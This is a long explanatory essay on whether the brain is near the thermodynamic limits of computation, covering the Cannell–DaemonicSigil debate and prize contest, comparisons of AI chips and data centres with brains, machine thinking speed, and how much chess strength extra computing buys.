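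One electronvolt (eV) is the energy an electron gains crossing one volt, about 1.6 × 10<sup>-19</sup> joules. Landauer's limit is about 0.02 eV. Cannell estimates that a bit with so little energy would be useless, because thermal noise would give it the wrong value 49 per cent of the time. At 0.1 eV the error rate would still be 1 per cent. A reliable bit, he estimates, needs about 1 eV, some 50 times Landauer's limit, and a conventional computer turns all of it into heat.

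Cannell models a wire as a row of tiles about one nanometre long, roughly the wavelength of a 1 eV electron. Each tile copies its neighbour's bit and erases the one it held, so a reliable signal dissipates 1 eV for every nanometre it travels. The brain has about a billion metres of nerve fibre, and Cannell assumes the average fibre carries 10 bits per second. This gives a minimum of about 1 watt for reliable signals, or 0.1 watts if the brain tolerates more errors.

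A synapse passes on a signal with a strength that depends on past learning. Cannell treats this as multiplying the signal by a stored weight, the basic operation of an artificial neural network. But the synapse is an analogue device that represents the result as an amount of electric charge, and small charges are noisy. At the roughly 70 millivolts that neurons use, a single charge carrier goes the wrong way at least 6 per cent of the time, so the synapse has to average over many carriers.

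The number of particles needed depends on the precision. A count of *N* independent particles typically varies by about √*N*. To tell 256 levels apart, as an 8-bit number does, the noise must be smaller than one part in 256, which takes about 256<sup>2</sup>, or 65,000 particles. Cannell's own formula gives about 100,000, which he says is also about how many ions cross the receiving membrane when a typical synapse transmits a signal. At a little under 0.1 eV per particle, a multiplication using 65,000 particles takes roughly 6,000 eV. The 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> multiplications that he thinks the brain does each second would then need between 0.1 and 1 watt.

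Wires and synapses together would then need between 0.2 and 2 watts, and Cannell estimates that the brain actually uses 10 watts. He concludes that the brain is within about one order of magnitude of the limit for a computer of its size. If the size can change, he allows for a gap of a few orders of magnitude, since a smaller brain would have shorter wires.

### DaemonicSigil's reply

*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023), a reply by the forum writer DaemonicSigil, disputes each of the three parts.

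DaemonicSigil grants that a bit may well need 1 eV to hold its value against noise, but argues that a machine can recover most of that energy when it erases the bit. Physics requires only *kT* ln 2 to become heat. Cannell had cited a paper by Michael Frank for the higher figure. DaemonicSigil points out that Frank assumes the loss of the whole bit energy in one section and explains in the next how a computer could recover some of it.

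The 6,000 eV figure for a multiplication depends on doing it in analogue form, which physics does not require. A digital machine that multiplies two 8-bit numbers and then discards both has to erase 16 bits. At 0.02 eV each, that takes at most 0.32 eV, nearly 20,000 times less than Cannell's figure. If the brain needs random noise, the case for a lower limit is stronger, because a machine can gain energy by absorbing a random bit from its surroundings.

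Moving a bit along a wire doesn't erase it, so there is no minimum energy for moving it. DaemonicSigil gives the example of a hard drive drifting through space, which carries its data any distance without using energy. The energy used to set the drive moving can also be recovered when it stops. Cannell had acknowledged that light and superconductors can carry signals with very little loss, but had dismissed both as impractical inside a chip. DaemonicSigil considers practicality a separate issue from thermodynamic limits, which no future invention could overcome, because someone could still make superconductors practical or find a third way.

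Cannell replied that he had only meant conventional computers, such as today's chips and the brain. He maintained that the whole bit energy does become heat in these machines, and that reversible computers may never be practical at room temperature. He conceded that he had sometimes left out the qualifier and should have written "limits for conventional computation".

He also argued that Yudkowsky must have been talking about conventional computers too, because it would be odd to single out the ions that the brain pumps along every stretch of fibre if the comparison were with a machine that moves bits without using energy. That is a reasonable reading, but Yudkowsky's words were "the thermodynamic limit", and someone showing how far the brain is from the best that physics allows could have mentioned the pumps to explain where the energy goes.

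DaemonicSigil's figure of 0.32 eV leaves out the energy needed to erase intermediate results. An ordinary 8-bit multiplier has about 300 gates, and Landauer's limit for all of them adds up to about 5.5 eV. Only a reversible circuit could get down to 0.32 eV, so the figure does apply to the kind of machine that Cannell had excluded. But even 5.5 eV is only about a thousandth of 6,000 eV.

### A prize for checking the argument

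Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel had been sympathetic to Cannell's view and had given a talk on it. Two days after DaemonicSigil's post, he published *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*. He wanted people to engage with the physics and didn't intend to judge who was right. More than a hundred technical comments followed, many about wires.

In *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses*, Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, agrees with Cannell that the wires in chips lose a lot of energy, but explains the loss differently. A transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, and engineers use the same voltage for the wires because it is convenient. A signal of 0.7 millivolts would be enough to rise clearly above the electrical noise in a wire. The energy lost in charging a wire grows with the square of the voltage, so using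 500 millivolts loses about 500,000 times as much energy as using 0.7 millivolts would.

Getting that factor back would take either billions of tiny voltage converters on each chip or a new kind of switch that works at about a millivolt. Byrnes believes both are physically possible and lists several candidates, including switches in which two conductors touch, but he isn't counting on any of them reaching a factory.

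He rejects the row of tiles altogether. When the voltage at one end of a wire a tenth of a millimetre long rises over a tenth of a nanosecond, it rises almost simultaneously along the whole wire. No part of the wire holds an old bit while its neighbour holds a new one, so nothing is copied or erased. Another participant traced the tiles to a 2012 paper by Cavin and colleagues. They had used the tiles to simplify an extremely dense chip in which every switch has to feed several others, and they calculated the losses in long wires with the same formula as Byrnes.

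Ege Erdil suggested testing Cannell's bound on a real cable, and a participant called spxtr calculated the loss for a commercial coaxial cable 100 metres long. If one watt goes in at 5 gigahertz, 94 milliwatts reach the far end and the other 906 become heat. At that strength the cable could carry about 160 billion bits per second. The loss is about 0.06 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10<sup>-15</sup> joules) per bit per millimetre, well over a hundred times smaller than the 10 femtojoules that Cannell gave as the low end for a wire.

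Cannell answered that he regretted the word "fundamental". He had meant a trade-off, in which a wire can lose less energy if it is thicker or slower, and a coaxial cable is far thicker than a nerve fibre. The brain's thinnest fibres lose around 10<sup>-19</sup> joules per bit per nanometre. Those with an insulating sheath lose about 20 times less, which he considers very close to the loss in the copper wires on chips. Evolution and engineering had reached similar losses with different materials, and he took this as evidence of a real limit. Byrnes calls the similarity a coincidence, since the chip figure follows from the 500 millivolts that transistors need. Byrnes's explanation has the advantage of using the formulas that engineers already use to design wires.

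The other open question was how much energy a reliable erasure needs. DaemonicSigil calculated, in the contest's comments, that energy of the order of *kT* should be enough to erase a bit with high reliability, so Cannell's factor of 50 is not universal. *Refining Landauer’s Stack* (Wimsatt, Boyd and colleagues, 2020) partly supports Cannell. It proves that reliable erasure needs far more than Landauer's minimum if the machine's controls follow a sequence that looks the same forwards and backwards in time, and it recommends using a sequence that doesn't. The factor of 50 is therefore a good description of how existing computers erase bits, but physics doesn't require it.

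In July 2023, in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, Gietelink Oldenziel awarded $150 each to DaemonicSigil, Byrnes, Erdil and spxtr. Cannell contributed part of the money. Gietelink Oldenziel, who described himself as a layman, said the debate had made him "much more skeptical" of Cannell's position. He thought the model of wires as tiles was probably invalid, but that many of Cannell's points about design trade-offs were sensible.

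### What the ions are for

Cannell's argument about wires is the weakest part of his case. His account of the synapse is harder to dismiss because there he directly answers Yudkowsky's point about ions.

One participant in the contest restated that point more sharply. Each signal across a synapse involves around 10,000 neurotransmitter molecules, which the cell has to take back up, and thousands of ions, which it has to pump out again. Every one of these steps is irreversible, so the participant doubted that the process could be within even three orders of magnitude of the best possible efficiency.

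Cannell replied that a synapse does more than pass on one bit. In his account, it stores a weight, multiplies the incoming signal by it, amplifies the result and adjusts the weight as the brain learns. Learning requires the most precision because the weight has to accumulate many small, noisy corrections. He estimated that a conventional digital circuit with all these functions would need 10,000 to 100,000 transistors, each using about 10 eV once its wiring is included. The circuit would therefore use about 100,000 to 1 million eV, while the synapse's 100,000 ions, at less than 0.1 eV each, use less than 10,000 eV.

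Cannell's minimum for the synapses depends heavily on the 8-bit figure for their precision. Each extra bit quadruples the number of particles an analogue device needs, so a 5-bit synapse needs 1/64 as many as an 8-bit one. Cannell himself cites measurements that found an average of 5 bits in synapses of the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory. He acknowledges that most synapses are less precise than 8 bits, but expects the most precise ones to dominate the total. If they don't, his minimum falls by more than an order of magnitude.

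In 2021, William Levy and Victoria Calvert published an energy audit of the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They attributed about 0.1 watts to computation, meaning the work a neuron does to combine its inputs, and 3.5 watts, 35 times as much, to communication, which covers sending spikes along fibres and releasing neurotransmitter. So Cannell was right that most of the energy goes to moving information. But 0.1 watts is no higher than the low end of his range for the minimum power the synapses could use, which suggests that his minimum is too high.

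Levy and Calvert also calculated that a neuron's computation uses about 10<sup>8</sup> times the minimum possible energy. This is much higher than Yudkowsky's figure of half a million, largely because of what Levy and Calvert count as computation. They count the information in a neuron's output, whereas Cannell counts a multiplication at each of its thousands of synapses, so by his accounting the neuron does far more work for the same energy.

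### What holds neurons back

Some of the brain's limits come from being part of a living body. Muehlhauser mentioned skull size and metabolism, and another is the slowness of the brain's signals. Cannell thinks this slowness saves energy, because a brain that did everything a thousand times faster would need about a thousand times the power.

Heat is also a constraint, though the contest showed that it is less rigid than Cannell had suggested. He calculated that the brain's surface gives off about as much power per square metre as sunlight delivers to the ground. If the brain were ten times smaller in each dimension and used the same power, its temperature would rise to nearly 1,200 kelvin. That figure holds only if the brain loses heat solely by radiation. A participant in the contest pointed out that blood carries the heat away and keeps the brain no more than about 2.5 °C warmer than the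 blood. An engineer could use a much colder liquid.

Cannell accepted that the radiation figure was only a starting point, but he stood by the underlying geometry, in which halving a brain's width cuts its surface area to a quarter, while the energy for its wiring falls only by half and the energy for its synapses doesn't fall at all. A smaller brain with the same circuits is therefore harder to cool. This helps explain why evolution didn't pack those circuits into a smaller head, but it wouldn't prevent engineers from doing so with refrigeration.

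Head size may not fully explain the limit on brain size either. Elephants and whales have room for much larger brains than people do, yet Cannell notes that their brain sizes levelled off at a similar order of magnitude. Elephants have more neurons in total than people, and long-finned pilot whales have more in the neocortex, about 37 billion compared with 20 billion. He suspects that an animal gains little from a brain too large to train on one lifetime's experience. If so, the limit would be data, and a machine that could learn from many lifetimes of experience wouldn't share it.

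### Simulating a brain and thinking like one

All of these comparisons assign the brain a number of operations per second. Another participant in the contest objected to that step. A computer's FLOP/s rating describes how many calculations per second the whole machine can do on numbers its user chooses. Nobody can use a brain to multiply 10<sup>15</sup> pairs of numbers. The brain's figure describes what a computer would need to imitate the brain's parts, and imitating them can take far more operations than doing the same job another way.

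The participant compared this to a container of gas. Simulating the motion of its particles might take 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, but that doesn't mean the gas is doing that much useful computation. Similarly, each synapse might be close to the best possible device for what it does, while the brain as a whole was still an inefficient way to do mathematics or plan a journey. Engineers can often remove a large share of an artificial neural network's connections with little effect on its behaviour, and the participant expected the same to be true of the brain.

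Cannell regards this as a question about software. People rate a graphics processor by the operations it could perform, even when it is running a badly written program, and he wants to rate the brain the same way. That is a consistent way to compare hardware, but it means his result is about how efficiently the brain runs synapses and doesn't yet show how efficiently it thinks.

Cannell also expects the brain's software to be good, because evolution shaped its wiring and learning rules over the same period in which it made cells so energy-efficient. Differences between people are evidence against this. In the exchange with DaemonicSigil, one commenter observed that people vary far more in intellectual ability than in how much energy their brains use. Cannell attributes much of the variation to differences in experience that build on one another, and these surely explain some of it. But whatever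 the cause, if two brains using the same 20 watts can differ so much in ability, the average brain could do more with its energy.

Carlsmith avoids the problem by claiming only that 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s is probably enough to do the brain's tasks. He warns that none of his methods directly indicates the minimum, because the most efficient way to perform a task may not resemble the brain's. If a better algorithm could do the same thinking with 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s, the brain's distance from the conventional ceiling would grow from 600,000 times to 60 million. The objection therefore doesn't undermine Yudkowsky's conclusion, which may even be understated, but it makes Cannell's much less significant.

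### What survives on each side

The disagreement is mostly about the minimum energy that one synaptic operation requires. The figures below assume 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second and a 20-watt brain.

| What one operation requires | Energy (eV) | Power for the whole brain | How much more the real brain uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasing 16 input bits at Landauer's limit (DaemonicSigil) | 0.3 | 0.05 milliwatts | 400,000 times |
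| 300 ordinary gates, each erasing one bit at Landauer's limit | 5.5 | 0.9 milliwatts | 20,000 times |
| 300 ordinary gates, each losing 1 eV | 300 | 50 milliwatts | 400 times |
| An 8-bit analogue multiplication (Cannell) | 6,000 | 1 watt | 20 times |
| A conventional digital circuit with a synapse's memory, learning and wiring (Cannell) | 100,000 to 1,000,000 | 16 to 160 watts | About the same, or less |

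Yudkowsky's figure of half a million is close to the one in the top row. It is a fair estimate of how far the brain is from Landauer's limit if an operation erases only about a dozen bits. But a machine could close that whole gap only if it recovered the energy of its signals and cleared its intermediate results without erasing them, and nobody has built a useful computer that does this. The number describes what physics permits, and Yudkowsky's critics are right that it doesn't predict what engineers will achieve.

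Cannell's claim holds in the bottom two rows. The brain is a very good design for a machine that erases its bits in the usual way, does everything a synapse does at 8-bit precision, and has only 10 or 20 watts. It is not near a thermodynamic limit, and Cannell no longer claims without qualification that it is. He has also written that a future reversible computer could obviously beat the brain on energy. His claim is weakest where it relies on the tiles and on 8-bit precision. The gap widens quickly when an operation needs less than he supposes, as the middle rows of the table show.

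The rows also differ on whether an AI would have to approach the limit. Suppose again that "near" means within a factor of ten. If the best possible machine is only 20 times as efficient as the brain, any AI that does more than twice as much computing per joule as the brain is already near the limit. If the best is 400,000 times as efficient, an AI could be 40,000 times as efficient as the brain before it came near. Both comparisons cover only energy per operation. Byrnes, who spent weeks on the dispute, never thought it bore directly on the danger from AI, because even a server that needed a thousand times the brain's power to do the same work would use electricity costing less per hour than the local minimum wage.

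## How today's AI hardware compares with the brain

If the central estimate for the brain is right, a 2025 AI chip does less computing per joule than a brain does. But each chip draws 70 times as much power as a brain, and companies install them by the hundred thousand.

### One chip and one brain

NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, sells a cabinet-sized computer called the GB300 NVL72. It contains 72 Blackwell Ultra GPUs (graphics processing units, the type of chip that does most AI computing). For operations on 4-bit numbers, NVIDIA lists two peak speeds for the whole machine, 1.44 × 10<sup>18</sup> and 1.08 × 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP/s. The higher speed also counts multiplications by zero that the chips skip, which NVIDIA labels "with sparsity". The lower speed comes to 1.5 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s per chip. Each chip draws up to 1,400 watts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares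 Blackwell Ultra's secrets*, so its peak efficiency is:

1.5 × 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP/s ÷ 1,400 W ≈ 1.1 × 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/J

That figure depends heavily on the precision of the numbers. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, and engineers use such numbers mostly to run finished models, not to train them. The same chip peaks at about 5 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s, or 3.6 × 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP/J, at 8 bits, and at half that at 16 bits. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives 1.4 × 10<sup>12</sup> FLOP/J at 16 bits for the H100, which NVIDIA introduced in 2022. At 16 bits, then, the newer chip is only about 30 per cent more efficient, so most of the rise to 10<sup>13</sup> comes from using numbers with fewer bits.

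| | One brain | One Blackwell Ultra chip (peak) |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 20 W | 1,400 W |
| Operations per second | 10<sup>15</sup> (range 10<sup>13</sup> to 10<sup>17</sup>) | 1.5 × 10<sup>16</sup> at 4 bits, 5 × 10<sup>15</sup> at 8 bits |
| Operations per joule | 5 × 10<sup>13</sup> (range 5 × 10<sup>11</sup> to 5 × 10<sup>15</sup>) | 1.1 × 10<sup>13</sup> at 4 bits, 3.6 × 10<sup>12</sup> at 8 bits |
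| Steps in a row per second | 100 to 1,000 | About 10<sup>9</sup> |
| Memory | 50 terabytes at most | 0.29 terabytes |
| Stored weights used per second | About 10<sup>14</sup> | 1.6 × 10<sup>13</sup> at 4 bits |

The last row measures memory bandwidth. The chip can read 8 terabytes per second from its memory, and a 4-bit weight takes up half a byte. The brain's figure is Cannell's estimate of how many signals its synapses handle each second, and each signal uses the weight stored at its synapse.

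The chip uses five times as much energy per operation as the brain at 4-bit precision and 14 times as much at 8-bit. The conventional ceiling on efficiency is about eight million times what the chip achieves at 8 bits and 600,000 times what the brain achieves. But the brain's lead isn't certain. If 2 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP/s were enough to match a brain, which is well within Carlsmith's range, the chip at 4 bits would already be as efficient as the brain.

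The comparison of memory is even less settled. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, get the figure of 50 terabytes by multiplying 10<sup>14</sup> synapses by 5 bits each, and they call it a vast overestimate. They also estimate how much information could ever get into a brain. The genome supplies at most 0.8 gigabytes, and a person who memorised things at world-record speed for 100 years without sleeping would add less than 4 gigabytes. One chip could store that total more than 50 times over. This estimate assumes that nothing enters the brain faster than people can deliberately memorise it, so it probably understates how much a brain learns.

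### A gigawatt of chips

If a gigawatt of power went entirely into chips that perform 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/J, they would do 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP/s, as much as ten million brains at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s each.

That calculation favors the chips, because it uses 4-bit numbers and counts only the power the chips draw. Epoch AI multiplies chip power by 2.5 to account for networking, cooling and other equipment. With that allowance and 8-bit numbers, a one-gigawatt site peaks at about 1.4 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s.

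The result for a real site is nearly the same. According to Epoch AI, the data centre that Amazon built for the AI company Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100 chips and a power capacity of about 1.1 gigawatts. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* lists an H100's theoretical peak as 1.98 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s at 8 bits. The site's total is therefore about 1.4 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s, equivalent to 1.4 million brains at the central estimate of the brain's computing power.

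| Computing that matches one brain (FLOP/s) | Brains matched by 1 GW of chips (4-bit peak) | Brains matched by a 1 GW site (8-bit peak) | Power needed to match all living people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>12</sup> | 10 billion | 1.4 billion | 0.8 to 6 GW |
| 10<sup>13</sup> | 1 billion | 140 million | 8 to 60 GW |
| 10<sup>15</sup> | 10 million | 1.4 million | 800 to 6,000 GW |
| 10<sup>17</sup> | 100,000 | 14,000 | 80,000 to 600,000 GW |

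The top row uses the low end of a range that computer scientist Ralph Merkle proposed in 1989, cited in *Topic Modeling the Reading and Writing Behavior of Information Foragers* (2019). Merkle counted logical operations, which are simpler than FLOPs. The bottom row uses the top of Carlsmith's range, which is also Bostrom's upper limit, according to *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018). Even if a computer needed 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP/s to match a brain, far more than Carlsmith thought likely, the New Carlisle site would match one.

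In every row, a gigawatt site does more computing than any single person's brain. At the central estimate, it uses about 800 watts for each brain it matches, 40 times what a brain uses. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that power costs 8 cents an hour. The equipment is a larger expense. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of New Carlisle at $35 billion, or about $25,000 per brain matched.

An AI can therefore have far more computing than a person without being closer to the physical limit on computing per joule. For energy efficiency, even claim (b) overstates what is needed, because builders can buy more energy, as they have been doing. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the power needs of the leading machines doubled every year, while their computing per watt grew by a factor of 1.34 a year. Over five years, those rates compound to 32 times the power and about four times the efficiency.

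Even with more energy, AI does not yet clearly have more computing power than all humans combined. In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put all the AI chips sold so far at the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s, or 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP/s. On the central estimate, that equals 30 million brains, less than half a per cent of the eight billion people alive. On the low estimate of 10<sup>13</sup> FLOP/s per brain, it equals three billion. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* report that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. Another year at that pace would bring the chips about level with all living people on the low estimate, but at 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP/s per brain they would still have only about a ten-thousandth of humanity's computing power. On the central estimate, matching everyone with data centres that use 8-bit arithmetic would take 6,000 gigawatts,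 while the world generates about 3,500 gigawatts of electricity on average.

The total for humanity is also a demanding standard, since eight billion people never work on one problem. Genewein and colleagues define superintelligence as a system that beats tens of thousands of experts. One gigawatt site has more than enough computing to match that many brains on the central estimate, but slightly too little on the highest.

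### How fast a machine could think

A million brains' worth of computing could run a million minds at human speed or one mind a million times faster. Yudkowsky and Soares consider the second possibility in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They calculate that a machine would be 10,000 times faster than a person even if each neural spike took a thousand sequential transistor steps.

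They begin with a deliberately naive model in which every neuron is either firing or silent, and fixed circuits compute which neurons fire next. Such a device would run at transistor speed, but they doubt it could do a brain's work, because real spikes vary in strength and fixed circuits can't learn. They then generously allow hundreds of transistors to represent each neuron's state, and a thousand sequential changes to that state for every spike.

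The thousand steps don't include determining whether a neuron should fire. Nobody has established how many steps this takes, but Yudkowsky and Soares would be surprised if it needed well over a thousand in a row, since biology mostly works in parallel. Another thousand steps would only halve the advantage, to 5,000.

The arithmetic is correct for a machine that has a separate circuit for every part of the brain, but nobody has such a machine. By Cannell's count, a large chip has about 100 billion transistors, so giving each of the brain's 10<sup>14</sup> synapses a single transistor would take a thousand chips. At the 10,000 transistors per synapse that he considers realistic for a digital circuit that also learns, it would take ten million chips. Existing AI chips instead keep the weights in memory and take time to move them in turn to a much smaller number of arithmetic circuits.

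In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell objects that a machine has to trade speed against memory and heat, because a given supply of energy can move only so much data per second. A designer can use that flow to run through a small memory quickly or a large one slowly, and Cannell thinks intelligence needs the large one. A 2021 GPU did enough operations per second to run a brain-sized network at brain speed, but had less than a thousandth of the memory needed. About a thousand GPUs could hold the network, and could then run a thousand copies of it at once, each still at brain speed.

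On newer hardware, it is still much easier to run hundreds of copies of a large network than to run one copy fast. A network with 10<sup>14</sup> weights of 4 bits each takes up 50 terabytes, and three GB300 machines, with 216 chips in total, have 60 terabytes of memory. Together they can read about 1,700 terabytes per second, enough to go through all the weights about 35 times a second, while a fast neuron fires 100 times a second. Running one copy would leave 99.8 per cent of the machines' arithmetic capacity idle, because each weight fetched from memory would be used in only one multiplication and one addition. More than 400 other copies could use the same weights as they were fetched, provided there was room for each copy's working data.

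Splitting one copy of an AI across more chips speeds it up, up to a point, because each chip has fewer weights to read. But the chips have to exchange results after each stage of the calculation. If a pass through the network needed 200 exchanges of five microseconds each, the network could not complete more than 1,000 passes per second, however many chips it used. That would be ten times the firing rate of a fast neuron. Smaller networks can run faster, as can those that use only some of their weights at each step, and an AI may not need as many weights as a brain has synapses.

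Heat is a weaker objection to a 10,000-fold speedup than to a millionfold one. If power rises in proportion to speed, as Cannell assumes, a 10-watt artificial brain would need 100 kilowatts to run 10,000 times faster, about what the chips in one GB300 machine already draw. The machine could be up to 60 metres across, because light travels that far in a ten-thousandth of the time a nerve signal takes to cross a brain. A machine of that width could shed 100 kilowatts easily. A millionfold speedup would be much harder, since it would take 10 megawatts in a machine no more than 60 centimetres across.

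Physics doesn't rule out a 10,000-fold speed-up, but it would take hardware that computes where it stores its weights, as the brain does, and that is as efficient as Cannell believes the brain to be. Yudkowsky and Soares write that digital minds could be overwhelmingly faster "using only computing hardware that already exists in 2025". Their claim is plausible for transistors wired for the purpose, but not for a brain-sized network on commercial chips.

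An ordinary speed for a large commercial chatbot is 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second, or about 75 words per second. A very good typist manages two words per second and a narrator fewer than three, so the chatbot is roughly 30 times faster. That may overstate its lead, since it may need more words than a person to reach the same conclusion. The model generates tokens in sequence because each depends on the ones before it, and a chip running at a billion clock ticks per second goes through ten million ticks per token. NVIDIA projects that its newer chips will produce ten times as many tokens per second for each user as its previous generation.

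Yudkowsky has also argued, in a passage quoted in Cannell's *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, that a skilled builder could make general intelligence with fewer total operations by running a billion of them per second in sequence, where a neuron can run only a hundred. A fast machine can do parallel work one piece at a time, but a slow one can't speed up a calculation in which each step needs the result of the last. Cannell replies that a purely serial processor wastes nearly all its circuitry. In one clock cycle, a modern chip can run either a single step of an ordinary program or tens of thousands of simple multiplications, and AI has advanced by using the parallel multiplications. Yudkowsky is right about the asymmetry, but neither he nor Cannell shows how many operations it would save. Models that reason in text already combine the two methods, doing parallel work within each token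 and producing a long sequence of tokens.

### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister, two biologists at Caltech, measured the speed of human thought by how much information people's behaviour carries. An expert typist hits ten keys a second, but English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces 10 bits per second. Competitors who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded memorise its position in about 5.5 seconds. The cube has about 2<sup>65</sup> positions, so identifying one takes about 65 bits, or about 12 bits per second. The champion at memorising binary digits reaches 5 bits per second, and the fastest card memoriser reaches 18. A few activities score higher, such as speech at 39 and reading at 28 to 45. The senses take in about a billion bits per second.

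On the same scale, a model that writes 100 tokens per second, at about four characters each, produces about 400 bits per second, 40 times as much as the typist. This agrees with the comparison of writing speeds because both comparisons measure nearly the same thing.

The scale counts choices that matter to the task, not the computing behind them. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) describes the rate as how much uncertainty about the outcome a person can remove each second. A brain that does 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s and produces 10 bits per second uses 10<sup>14</sup> operations per bit. The rate also doesn't reflect how good the choices are. A chess program that takes a minute to pick one of 30 legal moves produces less than 0.1 bits per second, but it can still beat every grandmaster.

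Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, thinks the figure leaves out most of what the nervous system does. He told The New York Times (2024) that including the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip would give a vastly higher rate, although he found the argument convincing for conscious tasks. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, accept the restriction to conscious tasks and apply the figure only to language, reading and deliberate choice.

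Even with that restriction, the finding suggests that machines have an advantage. Zheng and Meister stress that people pursue one line of thought at a time, and that even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another. A computer can examine many lines at once. But Zheng and Meister's measurements don't support their further prediction that machines will excel at every human task simply because their computing power doubles every two years. They didn't measure what computing power contributes to a task.

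### Operations and thought

The New Carlisle site has the peak computing power of 1.4 million brains, but it does less thinking than 1.4 million people, partly because some of its capacity sits idle. Operators reduce this idle capacity by serving hundreds of users each time the chips read the model's weights, but sites still run below their peak. If New Carlisle averaged a third of its peak, it would provide the computing power of fewer than 500,000 brains.

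Moving data also uses energy that operation counts leave out. Cannell calculated that fetching all the weights of a brain-sized network once, from memory chips three centimetres away, takes almost 3,000 joules. A hundred passes a second would therefore need 300 kilowatts just to move the weights. The brain avoids this because its weights stay in the synapses and only the neurons' signals travel. Cannell estimates that this cuts the energy spent on moving data by a factor of about 10,000. His 300-kilowatt figure is realistic for a single copy of the network, but several copies can share each fetch and split the energy. With a thousand copies, each would need 300 watts.

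A chip's speed also depends on the kind of operation. The GB300 machine does 1.08 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second on 4-bit numbers but only 10<sup>14</sup>, about 10,000 times fewer, on the 64-bit numbers that many scientific simulations use. Even for a single kind of work, output isn't proportional to the number of operations. Epoch AI found that over a year in which the world's computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, the capacity to run AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, grew 4.6-fold, an increase of nearly 80 per cent per operation.

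The largest unknown is the software. By Carlsmith's estimate, 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP/s is probably enough to match a brain given the right software, but nobody has shown that today's software is right. At that rate, a brain would do about 10<sup>24</sup> operations in 32 years (about a billion seconds). Training Grok 4, a language model that Elon Musk's company xAI released in 2025, took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> by Epoch AI's estimate, or 500 times as many. Grok 4 knew far more facts than any adult, but it wasn't a better thinker in every respect.

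The brain is still much better than a large language model at learning from limited language, an advantage that counts of operations per second don't measure. Xie and Alanwar cite an estimate that a person takes in 30 million to 400 million words by age 20, and that a large language model trains on 1,000 to 100,000 times as many.

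## How much performance extra computing buys

The effect of extra computing on performance is easiest to measure in board games, because the rules stay fixed and a program can play thousands of games against a copy of itself that has less computing time.

### Playing strength in chess and Go

Chess players measure strength with *Elo ratings*. The gap between two players' ratings predicts how they will score against each other, with a win worth 1 and a draw worth ½:

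expected score of player 1 = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*R*<sub>2</sub> − *R*<sub>1</sub>)/400</sup>)

Two equally rated chess players each have an expected score of 0.5 per game. According to *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, a lead of 200 Elo points raises the stronger player's expected score to 0.76, and a lead of 400 raises it to 0.91, or odds of ten to one.

In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) collected the ratings and computing power of chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and of Go programs since 1990. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 242 more rating points in chess and 246 in Go, or a little over 70 points per doubling in each game. A program with twice the computing power therefore scores about 60 per cent, rather than 50, against an otherwise identical program. They conclude that steady gains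 require exponentially growing computing power, because the same gain of just over 70 points took one extra processor in the early days and a million extra processors later on.

Some of the gains they attribute to computing may have come from better programming, because later programs were better written as well as having more computing power. They cite an estimate that a modern chess program could have played at Garry Kasparov's level on a 1994 home computer, three years before IBM's Deep Blue supercomputer beat him in a match.

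A cleaner test gives one program more time and changes nothing else. *Useful data*, a collection of tests on the free chess program Stockfish, includes a 1,000-game match in which one copy had eight times as much time as the other. The copy with more time won 561 games, lost 5 and gained 218 rating points. That is 73 points per doubling, almost exactly the historical figure. Running the program on eight processor threads for the original time gained only 179 points, because the threads can't divide the search perfectly.

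Newer versions of chess programs gain less from extra computing. Giving Stockfish 14 eight times the thinking time improved its results against Stockfish 17 by about 61 points per doubling in very fast games, 39 in games six times as long, and 21 in those longer games when they started from a second set of openings. *The New Chess World Champion*, written almost 18 years after Deep Blue's victory, describes the same trend, with estimates of the gain per doubling falling from 50 points to about 30 within ten years.

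One likely reason is that the best programs are running out of room to improve. In *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, Kenneth Regan shows how to calculate how much room is left. If a program drew half its games against a perfect opponent and lost the rest, the opponent would score 0.75 per game, so by the Elo formula its rating would be only 191 points higher. If the program drew nine games in ten and lost the rest, the gap would be just 35 points. The developers of Stockfish report that nearly all games between the top programs end in draws when they start from balanced openings. That doesn't prove that the programs would draw as often against a perfect opponent, since they might share the same blind spots.

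Chess engines are not perfect yet. Computer Chess Index (2026) rates the January 2026 version of Stockfish 19 points above its predecessor at the longest of three time limits. Researchers have worked out perfect play only for positions with seven pieces or fewer. The tables that record it take up 140 terabytes, and the longest forced win in them lasts 545 moves.

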